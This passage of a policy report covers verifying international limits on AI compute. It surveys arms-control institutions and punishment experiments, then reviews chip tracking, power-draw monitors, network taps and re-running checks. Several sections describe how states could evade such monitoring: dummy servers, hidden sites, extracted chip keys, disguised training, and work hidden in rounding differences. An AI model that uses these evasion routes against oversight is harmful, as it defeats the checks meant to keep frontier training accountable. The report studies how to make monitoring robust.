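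In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, 2026, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*). President Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may or may not signal a change of policy. The leaders set no timetable, and President Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). In early December, therefore, no treaty limited the two largest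 nuclear arsenals.

New START had no clause allowing a member to suspend it. Russia suspended it anyway over the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with whether the treaty was working. Members of a compute agreement should expect that a dispute over trade or Taiwan could stop inspections, and they need monitoring that would still provide some information if that happened.

### Four designs for an institution

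The bodies that governments have tried or proposed for controlling dangerous technology differ widely on the four questions that distinguish a central authority from a league.

| | Baruch Plan | IAEA | ABACC | CoCom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | The authority's own staff | The agency's own staff, mainly at declared sites | Argentines inspect Brazil and Brazilians inspect Argentina | Nobody; each member polices its own exporters |
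| Who declares a breach? | The authority and the Security Council, with no veto for the accused | A board of 35 states, by majority | A commission with equal numbers from both countries | Each member, after discussion with the others |
| Who punishes? | The Security Council, without a veto | States, alone or through the Security Council | The other country, which may suspend the agreement | Each member under its own laws |
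| Who can leave? | Nobody easily, because the authority would own the plants | NPT members, on three months' notice | Either country, on notice | Any member at any time |

**The Baruch Plan** came closest to a central authority. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations for the United States in June 1946, when no other country had nuclear weapons. An international body would own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant, from uranium mines onwards. The American report behind the plan had relied on early warning rather than punishment. The body would spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own. Baruch added swift punishment that no great power could veto.

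The Soviet Union objected that it would have to open its territory and give up its bomb project early on, while the United States would keep its bombs until the new system was working. Soviet leaders had no way to be sure that Washington would then disarm. They also expected the authority to side with the United States, which could count on a majority in the United Nations. They proposed that everyone ban and destroy the bombs first, and they insisted on keeping the veto. A UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

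A different timetable might not have saved the plan, because Stalin already wanted a bomb and his spies were helping him get one. But the objection would come up again if a country that leads in AI asked others to stop now and promised to hand over its own largest clusters later. A deal in which both sides give up something at each step would require less trust. The earlier idea of spreading plants across countries also suits compute, because a government that seized an international cluster would alert the other countries, which would have clusters too.

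**The IAEA**, founded in 1957, has its own inspectors but almost no power to punish. When its board finds a breach, it reports the state to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. After the agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, its members improved its ability to detect cheating by drawing up the Additional Protocol in 1997. The protocol lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples there, though each state can choose whether to accept it. Members did much less to strengthen enforcement, and an IAEA for AI would have the same weakness unless its designers corrected it.

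States have also designed inspections around what they are willing to reveal. Coe and Vaynman point out that Iran's 2015 nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where it could have tested bomb components. Inspecting the bases could have given the United States a list of targets. Iran would probably have refused a deal that closed this gap, which critics called a loophole.

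**ABACC**, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, is a joint agency the two countries set up in 1991 to inspect each other. Both had worked on uranium enrichment outside international inspection. In the 1980s both returned to civilian government, and their presidents visited each other's secret plants. ABACC's inspectors from each country check the other country. They know the technology well, and each government has a direct interest in what they find. The IAEA inspects as well, so if the two countries agreed to ignore a breach, they would also have to hide it from the IAEA.

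The IAEA has faced the trade-off even with these friendly neighbours. In 2004 Brazil put screens around its centrifuges to protect their design, and inspectors eventually agreed to check the material going in and out without a full view of the machines. ABACC has a good record, but Argentina and Brazil were already giving up their rivalry when they created it, so the shallow-treaty argument applies. Its record is better evidence that mutual inspection can keep a friendly relationship steady than that mutual inspection could restrain the United States and China.

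**CoCom**, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a supplier club that the United States and its allies used from about 1950 to 1994 to keep advanced technology from communist countries. It was not based on a treaty. Its members, who numbered 17 by the end, agreed unanimously on a list of goods to control, and each government enforced the list itself.

The best-known breach began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. A Norwegian state company supplied the controls. The companies described the machines falsely to get export licences. An employee of a Japanese trading firm reported the sale in 1985, about three years after the first deliveries. Japan punished Toshiba Machine lightly, but in 1988 the US Congress shut both companies out of the American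 market for three years, though this couldn't get the machines back. The penalty came from the member with the most valuable market, much as the threat of exclusion from German trading posts had made the Hanseatic towns comply.

CoCom restricted sales to the Soviet Union but could not control what the Soviets built with their own resources. A chip club would have the same limit. It would also need another way to restrain its own members, who may be closest to a dangerous training run.

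### Are chips like uranium?

A compute agency could keep a register of chips by serial number, starting at the factory, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of nuclear material by weight. CoCom could not track machine tools this closely.

Timing is harder, because a cluster that has been serving customers could switch to training much faster than a state could enrich uranium. The IAEA plans its inspections around how long a state would need to turn material into a bomb, and aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Occasional visits to a cluster would miss too much, so monitoring would have to rely mainly on some form of continuous measurement, as it did on the gate sensor under the INF Treaty.

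Civilian use is the most serious difference. The world has a little over 400 nuclear power reactors, each with one main use, while AI chips serve banks, hospitals, armies and film studios, often from the same building. A treaty that covered all of them would be among Vaynman and Volpe's hardest cases. One that covered only the few largest clusters would be closer to the nuclear case, especially if governments moved military work and customers' data elsewhere. Inspectors at those sites could still learn a company's most valuable methods, though engineers are working on ways to check a site without seeing its secrets.

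A neutral monitor could help by telling each side only whether the other had complied. As Coe and Vaynman warn, this works only if both sides trust the monitor to report a breach and to keep spies out. The CIA used the inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence, so governments have good reason to doubt that a monitor would keep spies out.

A training run produces software, which weakens the restorative measures that Iklé already thought too mild. INF inspectors could watch workers destroy a missile. When South Africa gave up six bombs, the IAEA could compare its records with the uranium that was left. Inspectors have no comparable test for deleted weights, because copying weights leaves the original unchanged and a copy fits on a few disks. They could still limit what a violator did next by monitoring the large clusters it would need to serve many users or train a successor model.

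### Breaches that nobody discovered

These breaches were often discovered by luck. An accident, a lost war, a family dispute and a disgruntled employee revealed much that routine checking had missed. Governments that hid their cheating better would not appear in the record, so the known cases give only a minimum for how often states cheat.

They also make discovery look faster than it is. Suppose that ten states cheat and each has a 5% chance of exposure every year. After 20 years, historians would know about six of them and would find an average delay of about nine years. The true average would be 20 years, but the historians' figure would leave out the four slowest cases, which would still be secret.

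Successful deterrence is equally hard to see. Inspectors may have stopped many governments from even considering a bomb, but a government that never tried to build one has no violation to disclose. In ABACC's case, a clean record could mean that inspections deter cheating or that neither Argentina nor Brazil has wanted to cheat.

Occasionally the fall of a government allows a nearly full audit of its weapons programmes. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators could search anywhere in Iraq and question almost anyone. They found that the suspicions behind the war were wrong, although Iraq had planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Defectors and officials revealed that the Soviet Union had been cheating on a far larger scale than most outsiders had believed. Such audits cover only governments that have lost a war or collapsed, and other governments may behave differently.

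Archives are more useful for learning why governments accepted or refused inspections than for learning how often inspections work. They can't supply the detection probability p in the cheating condition, because estimating it requires someone to know about violations that the inspectors don't. Before signing an agreement on compute, governments could create such a case by having a cooperating data centre hide a large training run and seeing whether the inspectors found it.

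## Laboratory experiments on who should punish

Economists can test on a small scale how the choice of who punishes affects cheating. They pay volunteers to play a game in which cheating is profitable, change one rule for some of the groups and compare the results. Because the groups otherwise face the same game, the rule's effect is much easier to identify than it is with treaties or medieval leagues, since nobody can rerun a historical case such as the inspections of Iraq with a different body in charge of punishment.

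Most of these experiments use a public goods game. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) uses a version in which five players each start a round with 50 points, which they can keep or contribute to a shared project. Each contribution gives 15 points to every player, including the contributor. Each player ends the round with 75 points if everybody contributes and 50 if nobody does. If only four contribute, they end with 60 each and the fifth ends with 110. Whatever the others do, a player earns 35 more points by not contributing.

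A common-pool game has the same conflict, except that players take from a shared resource, such as a fishery, instead of contributing to one. Each player gains by taking more than is good for the group.

### Talk and fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, used a common-pool game to test whether groups could keep promises without an outside enforcer. Eight students divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool. The group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the pool, but players who each pursued their own interest would together put in 64. Some groups could talk face to face, and in some each player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents.

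*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) gives the results as shares of the most a group could gain. These results are for the harder version, in which each player had 25 tokens and so could cheat on a larger scale.

| Rule | Share of possible gain | After paying fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Fines without talk | 39% | Gain wiped out |
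| One talk, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Group agrees on its own fines | 93% | About 90% |

Fines without talk were nearly useless. Players used them eagerly, but some who had paid fines took revenge on people they suspected of imposing them. Talk without fines worked surprisingly well, given that players learned only the group's total and could not tell who had cheated. Players insulted the unknown cheater, who often went back to the agreed amount. When each player had only 10 tokens, talk alone brought groups close to the maximum, and players broke their promises in 19 of 368 chances (5%). The rate rose to 13% when players had 25 tokens and so more to gain by breaking promises.

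The last row is the most encouraging for a league, but it comes from only four groups. Six groups of experienced players could set their own fines. The two that did not agree on any reached 56%, and their players cheated 42% of the time. Groups that can agree on fines may be more cooperative to begin with.

### Choosing to live with punishment

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) tested whether people would submit to punishment voluntarily. Eighty-four people in groups of 12 played 30 rounds, and at the start of each round every player chose one of two communities. In both, members played a public goods game with 20 tokens each. In one community, players could then spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one. In the other, they had no way to punish free riders.

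By the last round, 93% of players were in the community with sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.3 tokens and earned 51.4, while those outside contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Only six players were still outside, so the final comparison depends on very few people.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results from five of the seven met every criterion the researchers had set in advance. In Warsaw 83% of players ended up in the group that allowed sanctions, compared with only 64% in Oxford, and those players did not earn significantly more than the rest in either city. The pandemic forced the researchers to drop planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, so the result is well established only for Europe.

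Players could see each community's average earnings, which probably helped to attract them. Governments might likewise join a compute agreement after seeing it work for others. But free riders in the experiment could harm only each other, because each community had its own project. A country that stays out of a compute agreement can train a model that endangers the members too.

In both experiments the players punished each other, so the results are evidence about whether punishment helps and whether people will accept it. Neither experiment compared a league with a central authority.

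### When the innocent look guilty

Those players also had accurate information about contributions when they imposed fines. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied punishment when that information could be wrong. They had 339 people play 50 rounds in groups of three. Each player could keep 20 tokens or contribute them, which gave every member of the group 10 tokens. In some groups, a player who contributed had a 10% chance of being publicly recorded as not contributing. Ordinary punishment removed three tokens for each token spent, and severe punishment removed six.

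| | Accurate records: contribution | Accurate records: earnings | Faulty records: contribution | Faulty records: earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Ordinary punishment | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Severe punishment | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With faulty records and ordinary punishment, players earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if they had all ignored each other. Contributors who were punished unfairly were less likely to contribute in the next round. The drop from 22.0 to 19.1 is only weakly significant in a regression, and a simple comparison of groups can't rule out chance. Severe punishment restored most of the contributions, but the fines used up most of the benefit. In the cheating condition, a larger penalty can make up for false alarms, but this experiment suggests that the group may end up little better off than if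 it had never punished anyone.

False accusations also become a larger share of all accusations as behaviour improves. If every cheater is accused, along with 10% of honest players, one accusation in eleven is false when half the players cheat, but almost half are false when only a tenth cheat. Members of a compute agreement that was working well would therefore do better to investigate a first alarm than to punish straight away.

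People seem to make this adjustment themselves when their only sanction is to stop cooperating. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) found that players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma earned less as information got worse, but still earned more than the theoretical maximum when it was very poor. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) found that players sustained cooperation with both accurate and noisy information, and forgave more when it was noisy.

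A newer experiment by Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) tests whether players can learn from errors that tend to occur together. If a fault always affects the reports on both sides at once, a report against only one side means that someone really did cheat. Two countries that installed the same meters could reason this way if they knew how the meters fail.

In the experiments by Ambrus and Greiner, cheating was never mistaken for cooperation, whereas the main worry about compute is that monitors will miss a training run. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016) tested both missed cheating and false accusations and found that they did similar damage to cooperation, although players disliked false accusations more.

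### Paying for a police force

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) gave 100 people, in groups of five, the option of a central punisher. Each round, a player could sit out for a guaranteed €0.40 or join a public goods game and decide whether to contribute €0.50. If everyone contributed and nobody spent anything on punishment, each earned €1.05.

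Some groups had individual punishment, in which a player saw who had not contributed and could pay €0.50 to fine that person €1. Others had a "police", which players could support with a tax of €0.50 before they knew whether everyone would contribute. Each payment added €1 to the fine of every player who had not contributed. Eight groups had both systems. After ten of the 25 rounds in the main game, the experimenters extended the fines to players who contributed to the project but did not pay for punishment.

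When the police were the only punishers, few players paid the tax that funded them until refusing to pay became punishable. In the groups with both police and individual punishment, a majority then paid the tax in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared. If the other four players pay, someone who doesn't pay the €0.50 tax loses €4 in fines.

This fits what happened under the Articles of Confederation, when Congress could not penalise a state that refused to pay. However, the experimenters imposed the fines on non-payers without asking the players. Members of a compute agreement would first have to agree to such a rule, and those least willing to pay would have the most reason to object.

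Average earnings were also lower with the police, at about €0.51 a round with fines for non-payers, compared with as much as €0.79 with individual punishment. Most of that loss comes from the tax the experimenters chose, which was as large as the contribution itself and would leave €0.55 even if everyone behaved perfectly. A cheaper agency would waste less, so the experiment is better evidence about who will pay for a central punisher than about whether one is worth having.

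Before the fines for non-payers began, groups with both systems cooperated more than groups with only the police, although players didn't use either system much. Members of a compute agreement might therefore gain from keeping their own right to retaliate even when they have a central agency.

### Majority votes and dictators

The 2019 experiment by Ambrus and Greiner is the most direct comparison of punishers. Its 480 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In some groups, each player decided alone whom to punish. In others, a player lost 60 points if at least three of the other four voted for it. In the rest, the computer picked one of the other four at random to decide for all of them. Under every system, a punishment that involved the whole group took 60 points from the target and 5 from each of the others. Half of the treatments again had a 10% chance that a contributor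 would appear not to have contributed.

| Who decides | Accurate records: contribution | Accurate records: earnings | Faulty records: contribution | Faulty records: earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player alone | 23.3 | 53.7 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| Majority vote | 36.8 | 65.2 | 27.6 | 58.0 |
| One player picked at random | 27.6 | 49.6 | 21.0 | 45.9 |

Groups that voted earned significantly more than the other groups with both kinds of record. Players with a grudge could rarely find two others to support them, so contributors suffered fewer punishments and cheats could expect more of them. Groups under a "dictator" earned less than the 50 points a round that players get when nobody contributes or punishes.

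The voting system was stricter than a loose league, because once three players had voted to punish, the fourth had to pay as well. In a league like the Hansa, or in CoCom, a member could vote for a penalty and then not carry it out, which is closer to the treatment in which each player decided alone. The result therefore supports a mixed system, in which members decide by majority and the decision binds them all, rather than a loose league.

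The dictators were also a poor model of a central authority. They were ordinary players with money at stake and grudges, they followed no rules, and the computer picked a new dictator each time. They were more like an agency whose leadership passes at random among rival governments than one with a permanent staff.

A single punisher who keeps the job may punish more fairly than a crowd of individuals. Fischer et al. (2016), in *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, gave one player the sole right to punish in a game with faulty information. Punishment of contributors stopped, perhaps because nobody else could retaliate, but cooperation did not rise, so fairness alone may not be enough to make people cooperate. The economist Ernst Fehr and co-authors similarly found that punishment of contributors almost vanished when judges decided on sanctions.

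Voting does not always do better either. Van Miltenburg, Buskens, Barrera and Raub (2014) reshuffled their groups after every round and found less cooperation with voting than with individual punishment. Governments deal with the same rivals for decades, so experiments with fixed groups are the better comparison for compute agreements.

*Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) describes a field experiment on rules imposed from outside, in which Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis ran a common-pool game about harvesting a forest in ten villages. After ten rounds, people in five villages could talk to each other. In the other five, the experimenters announced a harvest limit at the level best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty that they kept private. Villagers under the imposed limit took more than those who could talk. Ostrom sees this as outside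 rules driving out voluntary restraint, though very weak enforcement may also explain it. Either way, a central authority with few inspectors could do worse than regular meetings with no inspectors.

### From students to states

The police in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment could not take bribes, leak secrets or favour a player, because the experimenters created them. Players could not refuse to pay a fine, because the experimenters took the money directly from their accounts. A compute agency would have to earn states' trust and obedience, and states have denied inspectors both in the past. These results therefore show roughly how well a central punisher might work after its members had solved the hardest problems of setting one up.

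The stakes were also small, with players in the two experiments by Ambrus and Greiner taking home an average of 27 to 29 Australian dollars. More importantly, someone who cheated in one round began the next with the same endowment as everyone else and was just as easy to punish, whereas a secret training run could make the cheater permanently stronger. Experimenters could test the effect of such an advantage by letting successful cheaters buy protection from later fines, but none of these studies did.

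The experiments also simplify by giving every player an equal vote. If the United States and China are the only parties that matter, neither can outvote the other, so majority rule gives each a veto. Voting makes more sense for a supplier club with several members, but a member that lost a vote could leave, whereas players in the laboratory had to stay in the group and lose the points.

Players acted for themselves, whereas an official who answers for a country has to satisfy colleagues, voters and companies. It's hard to say which way this would change the results. A ministry might be slower than an angry student to take revenge for a false accusation, or it might find it politically impossible to back down. Players also had nothing to hide except their contributions, so none of these experiments can show how much inspection a state would tolerate.

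## Technical studies of whether compute can be monitored

In the punishment games, the experimenters chose how often the records would be wrong. Members of a compute agreement would instead have to find out how often their monitors were wrong, and engineers have only started to measure this. A government would want to check three things about another party: how many AI chips it has and where they are, whether those chips are being used for a forbidden training run, and whether a declared training run or model test is what the party says it is.

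Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), written for MIRI, studied much the same three questions. It concluded that governments could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. But most of the methods it reviewed would need years of development first. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It also finds that methods vary in maturity. An inspector's visit would count as oversight, a cryptographic record showing that work ran as declared would count as proof, and a meter wired into a data centre would count as infrastructure.

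### How many chips a party has, and where

Supply-chain accounting starts at the factory, where the maker registers each new chip by serial number. Every later owner reports when the chip arrives, moves or breaks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for new chips while so few firms make them, since members could halt production if they lost track of the chips.

Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but has located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Most of those probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. Still, a million chips would be enough for a hundred clusters, each able to perform 10^25 FLOP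 in a month.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt cluster fits into a building of 2,000 square metres, and large cooling towers look out of place on a building that small. But a cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also less useful below about 10 megawatts. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and those near 0.1 megawatts use no more power than many ordinary businesses.

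These results come from sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. Satellites would probably miss a site of 1,000 chips, but such a site could cross the EU's threshold in 300 days.

Inspectors could start visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras almost immediately, but they would have to watch for deception. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the charges, the men showed inspectors dummy servers with serial-number stickers in place of the ones they had shipped, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip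 Exports*). Inspectors can guard against dummy servers by testing whether the machines work and by checking a running chip's identity using the secret key that its maker built into it.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper check that nobody yet uses for export controls. The inspecting government picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby office. Suppose an owner of a million chips has secretly moved 10,000. If inspectors ask for 300, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If the owner has moved only 1,000, the chance falls to about 26%. Delivering 300 chips would be a small burden compared with routine replacements. At one American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% of chips needed replacing each year, which would be 4,500 in a stock of a million.

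A location check can run every day without a site visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have built a rough prototype for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version.

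The timing can be trusted only if the key, the servers and the network between them are secure, and a capable government could attack any of the three. Scher and Thiergart worry most about the key, because anyone who extracted it could answer from another location. A chip in a warehouse can't answer at all, so a missing answer could mean a breach, a fault or a delayed delivery. Return requests would help distinguish these cases.

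The United States may soon require a location check on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in mid-November Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the act, said that Nvidia staff had told him, though never in writing, that they could meet the requirements.

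The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to choose a mechanism. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that on-site audits are only one option and that the text calls them "periodic", so a smuggler might know when to expect one. For an international agreement, the larger gap is that the bill covers only chips in foreign countries, so China would learn nothing from it about chips inside the United States.

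### Whether known chips are training a forbidden model

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to determine what the chips are doing. In compute accounting, each site logs its work, and inspectors check enough of the log to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has about 43 million chip-hours in six months, so inspectors would need to account for at least 83% of them. The largest sites are the easiest to find, but inspectors would need to account for a larger share of their chip-hours, more than 98% at a site with 100,000 chips.

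Limits on network traffic could reduce the need for a detailed log. During training, chips constantly send each other large updates to the model's weights, whereas a model that answers questions mainly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart describe a site where chips are split into groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could serve customers efficiently but could not easily train one large model together. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing any code, so they would learn few secrets. Engineers could probably build such a site with small changes to existing equipment. The slow connections are a form of hand-tying, but better methods of training over them would weaken the constraint.

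Another approach is to infer the type of work from a chip's power use. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work (idling, reading prompts and writing answers), so that it would flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among permitted work, the model detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

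Two earlier studies from 2026 that Kimpson reviews built classifiers from labelled examples of AI training. The classifiers were right 97% and 98% of the time in ordinary tests, but the detection rate fell as low as 43% against a disguise that the classifier hadn't seen. Comparing a chip's activity with its own permitted work avoids having to guess every disguise in advance.

The comparison depends on a recording that includes all permitted activity and no forbidden training. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously while the chip was idle, which made the mistake obvious. When the recording contained some forbidden training, the monitor could miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recording being made, repeat it over several days, and regularly test the monitor with known training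 work.

The experiment used one chip and a model far smaller than any frontier model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would also produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A forbidden run keeps thousands of chips busy for days, so inspectors could ignore most alarms and respond only when many chips had been in alarm together for an hour. This approach works if false alarms on different chips are unrelated, but a software update could trigger alarms on all the chips at once.

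*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper bound on the computation, of any type, that could be hidden within a site's recorded power use. The bound becomes much tighter when inspectors can re-run the work that the owner has declared.

Chips could also do some of the monitoring themselves. In one group of designs, a secure processor saves snapshots of an AI chip's memory or controls which other chips it can communicate with. The processor sits in a case that disables the AI chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an overview that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes features inside the chip as the most revealing option but one with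 severe security problems. An inspecting country would have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed or altered.

Whistleblowers can report both hidden sites and forbidden training runs, and they need no new technology to do it. If 50 people know about a violation and each has a 2% chance a year of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will report it within a year. But a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for about fifteen years. A training run may need far fewer people than that programme did, and fewer still as AI takes over more of the work.

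### Whether a declared run or test is genuine

An owner might admit to training a model but lie about its size or purpose. Curtis and Wyckoff explain a solution that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The owner would later give inspectors the code and data it claimed to have used, and they would repeat some of the training. If the owner's claims were true, the resulting weights would match the next snapshot. The inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips to check that the owner had reported every snapshot. The proposal needs new chips, so it would not cover the millions already in use.

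A more recent design uses network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya proposes to add them to existing clusters in four steps:

1. The taps record all the traffic between machines, and the owner keeps the recording.
2. The inspectors receive only a hash of each piece, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data says.
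3. Later, the inspectors choose some pieces at random, and the owner must produce data that matches the hashes.
4. Computers in a sealed room re-run that work and report only an answer that both sides agreed on in advance, such as whether it came from an approved model.

Each side would supply its own computers for the sealed room and compare results with the other, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. As with return requests, if 1% of the recorded work is forbidden, a sample of 300 pieces has a 95% chance of including at least one forbidden piece. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets in a working draft, and nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet them.

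Checking a calculation by re-running it is hard because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same calculation can give different results on different hardware, or on the same hardware with a different schedule. If inspectors accept approximate matches, an owner could hide other work in the difference.

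Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, used software to reproduce the exact outputs of several types of Nvidia chip without the same hardware and without slowing the original work. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system for running language models whose outputs matched exactly in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Two widely used systems did not always match, even in modes designed to give repeatable results. Both studies tested models answering prompts. Exactly repeating part of a frontier training run, which involves thousands of chips, would be a much larger test.

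Companies are now building trial systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says it is building a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring, and publishes both failures and successes. Tests like this are much more useful to a treaty negotiator than results from cooperative operators.

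Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, already allows some checks on private data. It runs a program in a protected part of the chip and produces a signed statement of what ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it suitable for less sensitive work at a limited scale but says the most sensitive work would need large investments in security. Inspectors could test a model in the protected area and compare a hash of its weights with a hash of the weights the company uses. This would stop a company from submitting a weaker model for testing. It wouldn't show that the test measures the right dangers, and MIRI notes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

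Cryptographers can in principle prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Cankaya's design uses such proofs as a backup until they mature. The two views are compatible because a method can work for a small calculation and still be too slow for a data centre.

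In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) argue that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Governments would have to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked and could use for private calculations.

### What the methods offer a commitment

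The table compares the main methods by what matters for a promise.

| Method | Stage in late 2026 | Chance of detection | Delay | False alarms | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | High above 10 MW if nobody hides the site, low below | Possibly before a site opens | Other large industrial buildings | Only what is visible outside |
| Inspections | In use for export controls | Good for declared sites, if unannounced | Until the next visit | Clerical errors | Layout and equipment |
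| Location checks | Prototype | Not measured against a state | Minutes to days | Network faults, chips switched off | Approximate location |
| Power sensors | Tested on one chip | At least 99.9% in that test | Seconds | One in 8.8 hours | Type of work |
| Taps and re-running | Pilot being built | Depends on sample size and complete records | Until the next audit | Rounding and hardware faults | Models and data, if the sealed room leaks |
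| Whistleblowers | In use in other industries | Unknown | Possibly years | Mistakes and grudges | Whatever the person knows |

The power sensor is the only method with a measured detection rate, delay and false-alarm rate for hidden training, and those measurements come from one chip. Nobody can yet reliably estimate p, the chance of detection, in the cheating condition for a real treaty.

Combining methods can raise p even if each one is weak. Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The three that rely on people could begin soon, but the other three could probably be evaded until engineers had done much more work on them.

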